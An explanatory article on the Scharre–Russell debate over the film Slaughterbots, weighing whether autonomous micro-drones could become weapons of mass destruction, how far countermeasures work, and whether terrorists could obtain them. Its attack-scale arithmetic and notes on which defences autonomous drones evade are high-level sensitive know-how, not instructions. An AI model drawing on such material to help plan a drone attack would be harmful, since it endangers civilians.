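# Paul Scharre's critique of the Slaughterbots film and the reply from Stuart Russell and colleagues

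## What did the film claim, and what did Scharre dispute?

*Slaughterbots* is a short film about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, find, select and attack targets without further human decision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released it in November 2017 to win support for an international ban. In the film, micro-drones small enough to fit in a hand carry out mass killings. About six weeks later Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, wrote in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that the scenario was science fiction. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind the film, answered in January 2018 with three co-authors, and Scharre wrote the final reply at the start of February. They disagreed about whether small armed drones could become weapons of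 mass destruction, and about whether a treaty would help.

### The film

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and has worked on artificial intelligence since the 1970s. He has also spent more than a decade on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russell (2022) says his part in the weapons debate began in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support in a new campaign against "killer robots".

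Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the idea for the film came from frustration that campaigners were failing to explain the risk to the public and to officials. A very senior Defense Department official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI of the *Terminator* films, but Russell was worried about a different danger. He wrote a one-page treatment, and a production company turned it into a script that kept little of the original. The institute paid for the film. Every drone on screen is computer-generated. The makers went through ten or fifteen names for the weapon because "drone" properly means a remotely piloted aircraft, and American officials did not want those mixed up with a treaty on autonomous weapons.

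The film runs for just under eight minutes. It opens with the chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, on stage with a new product, a tiny drone with face recognition, evasive flight and an explosive charge. A mannequin is used to show how the drone kills. The executive tells the audience that nuclear weapons are now obsolete and that a $25 million order buys enough "unstoppable" drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against their political opponents, including members of Congress and student activists. The drones can hunt named individuals or a whole class of people, such as everyone in a certain uniform. The Economist's *Military robots are getting smaller and more capable* (2017) describes a scene in which they work together to get into a building.

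Russell appears at the end for about forty seconds. He says that the film shows the results of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have", and that letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom. He adds that time to act is running out. Cussins (2017) made this warning central to the institute's announcement, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*.

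The institute timed the film's release for a meeting of diplomats in Geneva. The film went up on YouTube on 12 November 2017, and the next day Russell screened it in Geneva at a side event of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups. Delegates from 86 countries were in the city that week for the first meeting of a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed the subject since 2014. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2018), the campaign's coordinator, described the video as central to a "slew of media coverage" during the talks, but she did not credit it with changing any government's mind. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda endorsed a ban that week, bringing the number of states in favour to 22. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed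 even a politically binding measure. The states agreed to meet for ten more days in 2018.

The film did much better with the public. It had over two million views by late December 2017, and the Future of Life Institute's *Press Materials* reported over 70 million by November 2021, when the institute released a sequel. Matt McFarland of CNN called it perhaps the most nightmarish dystopian film of the year, and noted that the same campaigners had written about "armed quadcopters" in much drier language in 2015. Others called it scaremongering. According to a response in The Conversation, targeting algorithms, geolocation and facial recognition all existed already, and many armed drones were only semi-autonomous because of legal constraints.

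### Autonomy, swarms and scalability

Much of the later argument depends on three words that are easy to run together.

A weapon's autonomy depends on whether a person or the weapon picks the target. When his book *Army of None* came out in April 2018, Scharre told Michigan Public (2018) that his subject was a weapon that sets out alone and makes "its own decisions about who to kill". He added that simpler weapons of this kind were already in service. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, while a person at a console can switch them off. The film's micro-drone hunts people, and nobody supervises it from a console. Still, Scharre said in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations that "at some level a human is always involved". With the film's drone, a person is involved earlier, in deciding whom it should look for and when to release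 it.

In a 2014 report quoted in The Nation (2024), Scharre defined swarming as "cooperative behavior among distributed elements that gives rise to a coherent, intelligent whole". By this definition, a thousand drones would be a swarm if they shared what they detected and divided up the work, as the film's drones do when they break into the building, but not if they just took off together and then each followed their own instructions.

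Russell most wanted the film to show what he calls scalability. If every drone needs a pilot, an attacker who can recruit only fifty pilots is limited to fifty drones. Autonomy removes that limit. In the interview with Crowder, Russell compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each of them and the company can always buy more hardware. Once a machine makes the decision to kill, he said, "you can have as much death as you want". For this reason, he held that autonomous weapons "automatically" turn into weapons of mass destruction. That phrase customarily covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and Scharre did not accept that drones belonged with them.

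Russell acknowledged that his argument does not apply to small numbers of drones. Someone with a few dozen gains nothing from autonomy, since human pilots would fly them better. The need for pilots becomes the obstacle only with tens of thousands of drones. A small drone attack by an armed group is therefore weak evidence about scalability either way. Scalability also does not require swarming. Drones that do not coordinate can be used in large numbers just as easily, although Russell thought a high-quality version of the weapon would probably let several attack one person together.

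### The three articles

Scharre had served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to a biography from the podcast 80,000 Hours, and from 2009 to 2012 he led the Defense Department working group whose work produced Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". By 2017 Scharre ran the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

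His first article appeared on 22 December 2017. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) gives its opening, in which Scharre grants that the film "works great" as propaganda and then says that as a substantive argument for a ban it "fails miserably". Slick production, he wrote, helped to hide its leaps of logic. He reduced these to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces:

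1. Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
2. No effective defences against lethal micro-drones exist.
3. Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons out of the hands of terrorists.
4. Terrorists are capable of launching large-scale coordinated attacks.

Scharre judged that these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He thought something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the film's drones. He also doubted that a treaty would stop terrorists from building crude weapons, or even cover the weapons in the film.

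The list is Scharre's reconstruction of the film, and it fits one reading of the plot, in which militaries build the drones and they then "quickly fall into the hands of terrorists". All four assumptions must hold for that scenario, so a good case against any one of them would be enough to reject it. But the executive's sales pitch describes a buyer who orders enough drones to kill half a city, and the film never establishes who carries out the later attacks. A government that turned its own micro-drones on a population would need mass production and the lack of an effective defence, but not careless guards at an arsenal or a capable terrorist group. Scharre's doubts about terrorists, even if well founded, don't rule out that possibility.

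Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark published their reply, "Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'", on 23 January 2018. They were defending their own production, since Russell had originated the film and the other three belonged to the Future of Life Institute, which paid for it. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Aguirre, a cosmologist, were co-founders of the institute, and Conn handled its media work. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and they held that history contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive. They called the idea that an unregulated arms race in such weapons would make people safer "at best, wishful thinking". In a later interview for Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s lead in AI drone technology raises ethical questions*,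 Tegmark spoke more bluntly of "weapons of mass destruction that would be accessible to everyone".

Scharre's closing article, published on 1 February, was warmer in tone. CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) carries the opening, in which he thanked the four for a thorough, point-by-point answer and said he wanted to bring out the points of disagreement for readers rather than go on arguing. He wrote that people who agree on what is technologically feasible can still disagree sharply about how a technology will play out, for reasons that lie in sociology, politics and the behaviour of institutions as much as in science and engineering. In the same piece, Scharre expected armed groups to launch more attacks with many drones at once, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually with true swarming. He thought the attacks were unlikely to reach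 a scale that could reasonably be described as "weapons of mass destruction". Relations stayed good enough for the Future of Life Institute to have him on its podcast in 2020.

### The common ground on feasibility

Neither side thought any essential component was missing. Russell told Crowder that the weapon was "already essentially feasible" and would take a good engineering effort but no research breakthrough. He reckoned that in a few months a team could build a single harmless quadcopter that flies into a building, recognises a particular person's face and delivers a rose. He guessed that a wartime crash programme like the Manhattan Project could have a miniaturised, mass-produced weapon ready in less than two years. He was confident partly because such a weapon would be good enough for its users at 90 percent reliability, or even 50, whereas a self-driving car has to be right nearly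 all the time.

Scharre wrote that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". He was therefore applying the phrase "science fiction" to the film's plot, that is, to what governments and terrorists would do and how defenders would respond. The phrase was easy to misread. Robert J. Marks, the engineer who wrote the Mind Matters article, sided with Scharre against the film but wrote in the same piece that slaughterbots "are not science fiction", since the technology to build them exists.

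The agreement is also narrower than it sounds. Scharre conceded that an amateur could make something crude, while Russell's two-year estimate was for a polished industrial product made in very large numbers. Scharre's concession therefore doesn't imply any view on Russell's estimate.

The Economist had looked at the engineering in mid-December 2017, a week before Scharre's first article. Its evidence came from two American military research programmes on very small robots, MAST and its successor, DCIST. MAST had produced a cyclocopter, an aircraft whose blades turn like a paddle wheel, that weighed less than 30 grams. Cyclocopters are quiet and fly better as they get smaller, but near a wall their own turbulence reflects back and destabilises them. A 98-gram hopping robot coped better in confined spaces. The kind of teamwork shown in the film did not exist yet. DCIST aimed to create it, and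 the magazine expected that by the programme's end in 2022 the idea of slaughterbots might "seem a lot less fictional". It doubted that arms control would prevent this. In a passage that Law in Action's *Killer Robotic Insects* reprints, it wrote that if small robots can be made to collaborate, "someone, somewhere will do it". The magazine was therefore close to Russell on feasibility but closer to Scharre on the prospects for a ban.

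In April 2018 a Swiss government centre for drones and robotics, referring to the film, tested whether such a small weapon could kill, and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of survival. This result dispelled the suspicion that the film had exaggerated what a single drone could do to a person, but it did not weaken Scharre's argument, which did not depend on the drones being harmless.

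The prediction that no breakthrough was needed has had a more mixed record. In July 2026 Choussat (2026) reported that people still pilot most small attack drones by radio or fibre-optic cable, and that an AI targeting system takes over only for the last part of the flight. The main obstacle is telling enemy targets from friendly ones on a battlefield full of camouflage, decoys and waiting defences. This is even harder when drones have to work as a team, with some clearing a path for others. These difficulties are evidence against the film's depiction of machines cooperating smoothly. They are weaker evidence against Russell's narrower claim about hunting people by their faces, because he had assumed an attacker who, unlike an army with its own troops in the area, could tolerate a weapon that failed half the time.

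## Can small drones be stopped?

The executive in the film calls the drones "unstoppable". Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless against them a "farce". "Every military technology has a countermeasure," he wrote in a passage that Mind Matters quotes, and those against small drones were not even hypothetical. The US government was already working on ways to "shoot down, jam, fry, hack, ensnare, or otherwise defeat" them. He added that even chicken wire could stop the small drones. In the film, though, heavier drones blast holes in walls to let the small ones in. Scharre's answer was "simply layered defenses", meaning several countermeasures in succession, so that a later one can stop what an earlier one missed.

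In a 2019 interview for Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, he added that people were already working on countermeasures and would have more reason to invest in them as the threat grew. He also said that bullets work pretty well, and that a friend of his had shot down what turned out to be an American drone in Iraq in 2005.

Russell addressed the question in early December 2017, before Scharre's article on the film appeared. He told Crowder that the film's executive was bound to call the product unstoppable, but that he knew of no effective countermeasure, and that the Defense Department had been trying to develop one for more than a decade. The Navy had a laser that could shoot down one fixed-wing drone at a time, apparently a fairly large one, after focusing on it for quite a while. Russell suspected that it would fail against a very large swarm. The joint reply to Scharre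 made a similar argument. Alexey Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* summarises it as showing that defence against drones is not easy, and that drones acting together could even make holes in walls. "I imagine that people will come up with countermeasures," Russell said in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, but he argued there that mature autonomous weapons would be as unstoppable as nuclear ones.

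Scharre and Russell were partly addressing different questions. Scharre's point was that a defence exists, which a soldier proves by shooting down a drone with a rifle. Russell's doubts were mostly about stopping large numbers of drones and having the defence in the right place. The rifle shot does little to show whether anyone could afford to stop ten thousand drones, and it doesn't help people at a street market where there is no soldier.

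### How each countermeasure works

Every defence except fixed barriers depends on detecting the drone first. TheBlaze's *Killer drones have conquered the skies* lists radar, radio-signal sensors, visible-light and infrared cameras, and microphone arrays as the usual means in 2026. Defenders must then identify what they have found, since a small aircraft over a city may belong to a delivery firm or a news crew. None of these sensors is enough alone. Radar has trouble with small, slow objects close to the ground, radio sensors can't detect a drone that isn't transmitting, and traffic noise interferes with microphones.

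Guns, missiles and lasers get most of the money, but according to Norsk Luftvern's *Soft Kill* (2026) the most widely deployed systems use other means, such as jamming. A piloted drone needs a radio link that carries commands to it and video back. A jammer transmits so much energy towards the drone that these signals no longer get through. The trade magazine European Security & Defence describes jamming as a workable answer to the first generation of drones. Jamming would not affect the film's drones, which take no commands after launch. A month before Scharre's article, Nicholas Weaver pointed out in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017) that there is nothing to jam if the operator and weapon do not communicate. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of unconventional weapons, argued in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on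 Drone Swarms* (2021) that jamming gives armies a reason to want autonomy, so its success encourages weapons that it cannot stop.

Jamming may still affect autonomous drones that navigate by satellite, because a jammer can drown out the satellite signal too. It can also target the links between members of a swarm. Scharre (2015), in *Counter-Swarm*, a guide to defeating swarms that he wrote two years before the film, proposed jamming those links so that the swarm would "collapse" into separate drones, each easier to defeat. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, adds that this has no effect on drones that are merely launched together, because they have no such links. In the film's scenario, jamming might keep the heavy drones and the small ones from working together to break into a building, which would make a wall or a screen of chicken wire more effective.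 A drone already outdoors and searching for a particular face would continue on its own.

Defenders can also try to deceive or hijack drones. Scharre's 2015 article discusses feeding a swarm false data, luring it onto unfavourable ground, and hijacking it. He thought autonomy made hijacking more dangerous for the swarm's owner, because an intruder could turn the swarm on friendly forces with "a few lines of code". Breaking Defense mentions that carefully placed reflective tape can fool some object-recognition software. Autonomy therefore protects a drone from one countermeasure but exposes it to another. But deception requires some knowledge of the drone's software, which defenders are unlikely to have before the first attack.

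Chicken wire needs no sensor, power supply or operator, and a net works the same way whether a person or a computer is flying the drone. But a net protects only what is behind it, and somebody has to put it up beforehand. Much existing security was designed for other threats. Kallenborn gave the example of the concrete bollards around government buildings in Washington, which keep truck bombs away but which a drone can fly over. Some nets are mobile. Popular Science's *No one knows the best way to stop a drone* lists net guns, drones carrying nets and a bazooka that fires one, along with the Dutch police's eagles, and describes an industry with as many outlandish promises as useful tools.

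Machine guns are a cheap way to stop a drone once radar has found it. In 2015 Scharre pointed to the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects warships, and to a similar system on land. But a gun can only shoot at one target at a time, and bullets that miss may hit something else.

Interceptor drones chase the attacker and ram it or catch it in a net. Scharre was interested in swarms of them. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, was planning a dogfight between two swarms of fifty drones, and he thought better algorithms might matter more in such a fight than better aircraft. When Crowder suggested the same defence, Russell called it a possibility but said the defending drones would have to be in position almost everywhere that someone might attack.

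Lasers and high-powered microwaves run on electricity, so each shot costs little after the equipment is bought. A laser has to burn through drones one at a time. A microwave weapon can disrupt or destroy all the electronics in a wide area, which makes it the most direct answer to a large swarm. Scharre acknowledged that the range of microwave weapons was short in 2015. Russell was sceptical of electromagnetic pulse weapons in general, because he thought manufacturers could harden their devices against them.

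### Numbers and cost

Layered defence is appealing because no single layer has to be very good. Suppose that each of three layers stops 80 percent of the drones that reach it, and that the layers fail independently. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of the drones get through all three, which is eight out of a thousand.

The calculation assumes that 80 percent stays 80 percent however many drones come. That is roughly true of a net, and of a microwave pulse within its range, but not of a gun or a stock of missiles. For those, a better description comes from the salvo equations, which the naval analyst Wayne Hughes devised for missile battles between ships and which Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, applies to cheap drones. In simplified form:

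losses = (N − D) / w

Here N is the number of accurate weapons arriving together, D is the number the defence can stop in that time, and w is the number of hits needed to disable one target. If D is at least N, there are no losses. A defence that can stop twenty drones at once stops every drone in an attack by twenty, but lets 980 through in an attack by a thousand. This is why a saturation attack, which uses more weapons at once than the defence can stop, is so different from a series of small attacks.

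On the 2021 podcast, Kallenborn described a study in which students at the Naval Postgraduate School modelled an attack by eight drones on an American destroyer. Four were Israeli Harops, which circle an area and dive onto a target, and four were of a commercial type. About four of the eight typically got past the ship's defences. Kallenborn was speaking from memory, and the study modelled the equipment of a few years earlier. Still, a destroyer has radar, guns, missiles and a trained crew, and hardly any civilian site is as well protected. The result is hard to reconcile with "simply layered defenses", at least for the layers the ship had at the time.

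Scharre recognized the cost problem in 2015, when he wrote that swarms were "devilishly hard to target" and that shooting down a thousand-dollar drone with a million-dollar missile was not a cost-effective strategy. He imagined hundreds of drones with explosives flying at the windows of the Oval Office or at an open-air public event, and said that the commercial technology of the day made this possible. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he is much more confident that small drones can be stopped. The two positions can be reconciled, because in 2015 he also wrote that nothing is invulnerable and described cheaper ways to fight back, though most of these were still in development.

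### Interception in wartime

By 2026 both sides could cite extensive combat as evidence. Choussat attributes drone damage to the few drones that get past jamming, microwave weapons, missiles, automatic cannon, interceptor drones and nets. This layered defence is much like the one Scharre described, and it stops enough drones to show that they are not "unstoppable". Yet Choussat also says that drones cause 80 percent of the casualties in Ukraine.

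Cost explains how both can be true. Choussat puts the price of a small attack drone at about $500. If three out of four fail, each one that arrives costs the attacker $2,000, which is still very little beside the price of an armoured vehicle. Defence can be far more expensive. Over the Strait of Hormuz, the United States has been spending millions of dollars to intercept Shaheds, Iranian attack drones that cost tens of thousands, which is close to the bad bargain that Scharre warned about in 2015. A government may well decide that protecting a crowded theatre is worth a million-dollar missile, but it can buy only so many missiles, and the attacker may be able to send more drones than that.

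Most of these drones still have human pilots, so jamming accounts for some unknown share of the losses, and that share would shrink against drones that need no link. Choussat expects autonomy to gradually weaken the defences for this reason. Both armies already avoid jamming without autonomy by flying drones that trail an optical fibre instead of using a radio link. The newsletter Trench Art describes a Ukrainian prototype meant to stop them, a spinning length of razor wire that would cut the fibres as they settle on the ground. Nobody outside the project seems to know whether it works. Scharre's rule that every military technology meets a countermeasure fits this case well, but countermeasures are countered too, and the rule can't be used to predict which side will be ahead at a given time.

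Nets have worked better against drones than their critics might have expected. In 2023 Pavlo Tsybenko, who ran a school for drone pilots outside Kyiv, told Politico that a fast attack drone costing up to $400 was almost impossible to shoot down and that "only a net can help". He predicted that nets would soon have to go up over European cities, or at least over government buildings, according to the extract in Bruce Schneier's *The Future of Drone Warfare*. As a trainer of attack pilots he had some reason to exaggerate what the drones could do, and Choussat's account of how few get through suggests that he did. But he agreed with Scharre about nets, and he was talking about drones much more powerful than the film's. Kallenborn had also suggested in 2020, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, that states might "just hang nets everywhere" if such weapons became common. People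 can live under nets if they have to, but covering public squares with them would be a heavy burden on a country, even if it kept people safe.

Even military sites can lack the right protection. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones that it had smuggled close to them. A commentary quoted in *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (Schneier, 2025) observed that militaries that had relied on electrified fences and guard posts would now have to defend against cheap drones from above. By then Russia had more than three years' experience of drone warfare and, as Scharre's 2019 argument would predict, a strong incentive to invest in countermeasures, but it had still left some of its most valuable aircraft exposed.

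### Cities, crowds and airports

Weaver, a computer security researcher in Berkeley who also ran a company developing low-cost autonomous drones, had worried about civilian settings from the start. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was already funding work on protecting military convoys from swarms, but he could find no equivalent for towns, where the problem is harder. Police can't fire bullets or lasers in a busy street, a city would consider a million-dollar system far too expensive, and secret equipment can't be carried in police cars. Weaver wanted something cheap and safe enough that a stray shot would "annoy or injure instead of maim or kill". He proposed that the National Science Foundation award many small research grants and that the Department of Homeland Security turn the promising results into products, so that factories could produce defences quickly when they were needed.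 His proposal is broadly consistent with Scharre's optimism about countermeasures, but Weaver did not think they would appear by themselves. In 2025, Schneier was still asking for more research on disabling drones remotely and automatically.

The battlefield evidence therefore does not transfer directly to a city, where drones would be harder to stop in some ways and easier in others. Soldiers at the front expect drones, watch for them and have guns to hand. A crowd has no warning, and its defenders must pick out the hostile drone among harmless ones, avoid dropping wreckage on people, and avoid jamming signals that the rest of the city needs. But most of the weapons in Ukraine are larger than the film's micro-drone. Turchin estimated that the cheap small drones on sale in 2018 could fly only one or two kilometres, so an attacker would have to bring them close to the crowd, and ordinary doors,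 walls and window screens would obstruct them more than they would a drone that can wreck a vehicle.

A single event is the easiest civilian target to protect. Security forces had portable jammers at the Pope's funeral in April 2025, as European Security & Defence notes. The place and time were known, so the authorities could gather scarce equipment and trained people there for a day. Those jammers would have been of some use against a piloted drone, but of little use against one that needed no radio link.

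Airports need protection every day, and an attacker can close one without hitting anything. Kallenborn pointed out that a few hundred cheap drones over an airfield could keep aircraft on the ground, because nobody wants to risk a drone going into an engine. Airlines would not resume flights if a defence stopped only three drones in four.

Ordinary streets are even harder to protect. Turchin argued that only a small group of people can be protected well, and only for a short time, since most people cannot stay in a basement for more than a few days. He was imagining a worldwide attack, far larger than the one in the film. Protecting a single city would be easier, because people could go indoors while the police and the army brought in equipment. The number of people killed before then would depend on how many drones there were and how quickly they found their victims. Breaking Defense suggested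 that such an attack might work only once, like the hijacking of airliners with box cutters on 11 September 2001. Scharre's argument about incentives is most convincing for the period after that first attack.

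## Could terrorists obtain and use enough drones to kill on a mass scale?

An attacker can try to overwhelm good defences by sending more drones. Whether a terrorist group could do this depends on the three assumptions on Scharre's list that do not concern defence: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out a large coordinated attack.

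### Ten million drones in three trucks

More than a year before the film, Russell told Topol (2016), in the BuzzFeed article *Attack of the Killer Robots*, that about three million one-inch quadcopters would fit in a large truck, so three trucks could bring ten million weapons to New York. He said that "only 5 or 10%" would need to find a target and that three people could write the program and launch the drones. *Our tiny autonomous killer drone future* reprints the passage.

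Three truckloads actually make nine million, which Russell rounded up. If each successful drone kills one person, the calculation is:

deaths = N × p

Here N is the number of drones launched and p is the share that get through and kill someone.

| Drones launched | 1% succeed | 5% succeed | 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

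The result depends far more on how many drones the attacker can get than on the number of trucks. Russell later spoke of a million drones per truck, in a Guardian interview that funkervogt quotes in a discussion forum post, *Small killer robots could wipe out whole cities of people*. At that rate ten million drones would need ten trucks, and anyone who already had that many drones would have little trouble getting the trucks. The table also overstates how well small attacks would do, because it holds p constant, while guns and missiles are much more effective against a hundred drones than against ten million.

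Russell said in 2016 that such weapons could arrive in two to three years, but they did not. According to a World Economic Forum article (2022), the smallest practical size for a fully autonomous quadcopter was about 50 centimetres, because of the computing hardware and power supply it had to carry. A drone that size takes up several thousand times the space of a one-inch drone, so Russell's truck would have held only a few hundred. The article predicted that special-purpose chips would reduce the size to a few centimetres, at which point a million drones would fit in a shipping container.

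### Will governments mass-produce them?

According to Turchin's summary, Russell and his co-authors replied to Scharre that nations may have an incentive to build large drone armies. Aguirre (2020) developed this argument in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that these drones would leave buildings and infrastructure standing, which makes them more useful than nuclear weapons to a state that wants to seize territory. He thought mass production might lower the price to about $100 each.

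In his 2021 conversation with Russell for the Future of Life Institute, Kallenborn described a different incentive to mass-produce drones. The United States has spent decades buying very expensive aircraft and ships, and large numbers of cheap drones might disable them. The Naval Postgraduate School had begun early modelling of a million drones operating together in the air, on the water and below it. But a country that wants to disable fighter jets does not need a weapon that uses facial recognition to target people. Kallenborn's argument is therefore a better reason to expect mass production of drones in general than of the film's drone.

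Governments also have reasons not to build cheap weapons of mass destruction. Russell recalled that biologists, and then Henry Kissinger, persuaded President Nixon to give up biological weapons, partly by arguing that such cheap weapons would spread and enemies would use them against American civilians. Russell was arguing for a ban on drone swarms, but the example also gives Scharre some support, since it shows a government concluding that such a weapon would make it less safe.

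The war in Ukraine has since shown that states will make small lethal drones in huge numbers. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites a Reuters report from April 2025 in which President Putin said Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more. Ukraine's output is also in the millions. Even so, Russia would have needed almost seven years at that rate to fill Russell's three trucks, and most small attack drones still have human pilots, unlike the ones he had in mind.

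Parts of the film's weapon have appeared at the front, but not the complete weapon. *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, an essay that sides with Russell on the danger, says that armies already use fist-sized reconnaissance drones and that semi-autonomous weapons such as the Russian V2U can track people. A manufacturer would still have to combine the small airframe, the tracking and a weapon, and then make the result in bulk. The essay treats this as a short step. That may be right, but both armies have had strong reasons to build such a weapon and have mostly bought larger drones with human pilots. This supports Scharre's doubt that governments would build micro-drones for mass killing, although they have been willing to build other lethal drones by the million.

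Russell found the slow progress puzzling. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls that his robotics colleagues had expected autonomous weapons in "18 months, tops", while arms control groups were saying 20 to 30 years. By 2021 he knew of several such weapons on sale but had seen no demonstration of 10,000 drones fighting as a unit. The American demonstrations he knew of involved up to about 250 drones using fairly simple tactics. He still estimated that a crash programme would take less than two years, but no government has announced one, so his estimate remains untested.

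### Would the weapons leak?

Russell's main evidence that weapons would leak from armies was the Kalashnikov rifle. He told Kallenborn that 75 million are in private hands, and called it "completely naive" to think armies could make millions of swarm weapons and keep them all. He, Tegmark and the computer scientist Toby Walsh had argued in 2015 that terrorists might one day buy thousands or even millions of killer drones on the black market. Companies were already advertising autonomous weapons by 2021. The Turkish firm STM was promoting its football-sized Kargu drone as having "autonomous hit capabilities" and face recognition, and Russell said a customer could buy as many as it could afford.

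Scharre did not deny that terrorists would get armed drones. In the passage that Mind Matters quotes, he wrote that there is "nothing we can do" to keep the underlying technology from them, and compared it with the cars that terrorists drive into crowds. He distinguished crude weapons, which people can make from hobby drones, from military-grade ones, which governments might still be able to guard. The film's scenario depends on terrorists having military-grade weapons, since its drones are polished products from a large manufacturer.

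The Kalashnikov comparison is strong evidence that some military drones would leak, but weaker evidence that one group could get enough of them. Those 75 million rifles spread over decades among a vast number of owners, and no terrorist group has anything like a million. An attack on the scale Russell described would require one buyer to collect millions of working drones without a supplier, a customs officer or an intelligence service noticing. Ten thousand would be easier to hide, but if 5 percent got through, they would kill 500 people, which would be a massacre but far smaller than killing half a city.

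Russell's position in 2019 was fairly close to this. He told Breaking Defense that the technology for a working prototype existed and that the barrier was mass production. He thought that no spy agency or inspectorate could find everyone making drones in small numbers, and that the important thing was to keep very large quantities off the market.

Kallenborn thought the risk of leakage depended on the kind of swarm. A force that combined drones with robotic tanks or artillery would be hard for a small group to acquire. Quadcopters and the software that lets them cooperate would spread much more easily. Russell agreed, and said this was why he had been talking about large numbers of small devices.

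### "Garage Bots"

A group that could not buy autonomous weapons might try to build them. In the "Garage Bots" chapter of *Army of None*, Scharre investigated whether someone could turn commercially available drones into an autonomous weapon, and wrote that he was "terrified" by what he found.

The chapter begins with a Connecticut teenager who armed a drone with a handgun in 2015. He fired it by remote control on his family's land, and the authorities found that he had broken no law. Scharre watched a quadcopter made by Shield AI, a company with a grant from the US military, explore and map a house without a pilot. Another group of engineers started with free online software and taught a drone to find a crashed helicopter by itself.

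Scharre had taken only one programming course in college, but it took him about ten seconds to find free software that could recognise human faces. He also visited a selective high school near his home, where every first-year student builds a robot that can get through a maze. A teacher there told him that a class had once taken two years to build a robot tour guide, and that a similar project now took nine weeks.

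He concluded that the know-how for lethal autonomous weapons was already available to individuals as well as states. He asked what would stop "a technologically inclined terrorist" from building a swarm of people-hunting weapons and releasing it in a crowd, and said it might take "some engineering and some time". The chapter names Russell as an advocate of a ban but does not mention the film.

This sounds surprisingly like the film that Scharre had called science fiction four months earlier. But the chapter is about whether an amateur could make an autonomous weapon at all, and its examples are mostly single machines, many built by professional engineers or unusually able students with a well-equipped workshop. A talented student who can build one robot in nine weeks still cannot build ten thousand. The chapter gives reason to worry about a swarm of a few dozen, but little reason to expect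 a homemade weapon of mass destruction.

### Could terrorists organise the attack?

Kallenborn's favourite example of terrorist incompetence was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He recalled that it had around a billion dollars in resources and help from former Russian military personnel. The cult also tried to produce botulinum toxin, which kills in minute doses. One member fell into a vat of what the cult believed was the toxin and came out unharmed.

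Russell replied that Aum Shinrikyo had to make its own weapons because no company sells chemical and biological ones, but companies do sell autonomous weapons. Buying a finished product takes far less skill than running a laboratory, so Aum's failure is little evidence about what terrorists could do with drones leaked from an army. His answer is persuasive about skill, but it depends on terrorists getting leaked drones, and the case for leakage is weakest for very large numbers of drones.

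Terrorists have also been slow to take up drones. Kallenborn found no sign of terrorist interest in remote-controlled aircraft before Aum Shinrikyo's, which came decades after the technology appeared. He thought such groups change their methods mainly when new security measures force them to. The Islamic State used drones on an exceptional scale, flying about 300 in one month during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, but it still held territory and was fighting a war, which most terrorist groups are not. Russell said that older military drones could require up to 15 people each, whereas a small organisation can operate a drone the size of a pizza box.

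Even a group capable of a mass drone attack may prefer simpler weapons. A reader's comment on *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* points out that terrorists who want to kill civilians at random already have guns and vehicles, which cost less and need less preparation. This is a good reason to expect few drone massacres, but it does not apply to a group that wants to kill particular people behind a guarded perimeter.

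### Scharre's forecast and the record since

In his closing article of February 2018, Scharre pointed to two attacks from the previous few weeks. One group had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and another had used three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. He called both saturation attacks. Turchin says the Syrian attack involved 31 drones, which cost about $200 each and did millions of dollars in damage.

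Based on these attacks, he forecast that armed groups would launch larger and more autonomous ones, and eventually true swarms, but probably not on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. War on the Rocks describes a more alarming report from the same month, February 2018, which predicted that AI would let low-skilled terrorists do far more damage and use swarms for "rapid, coordinated attacks".

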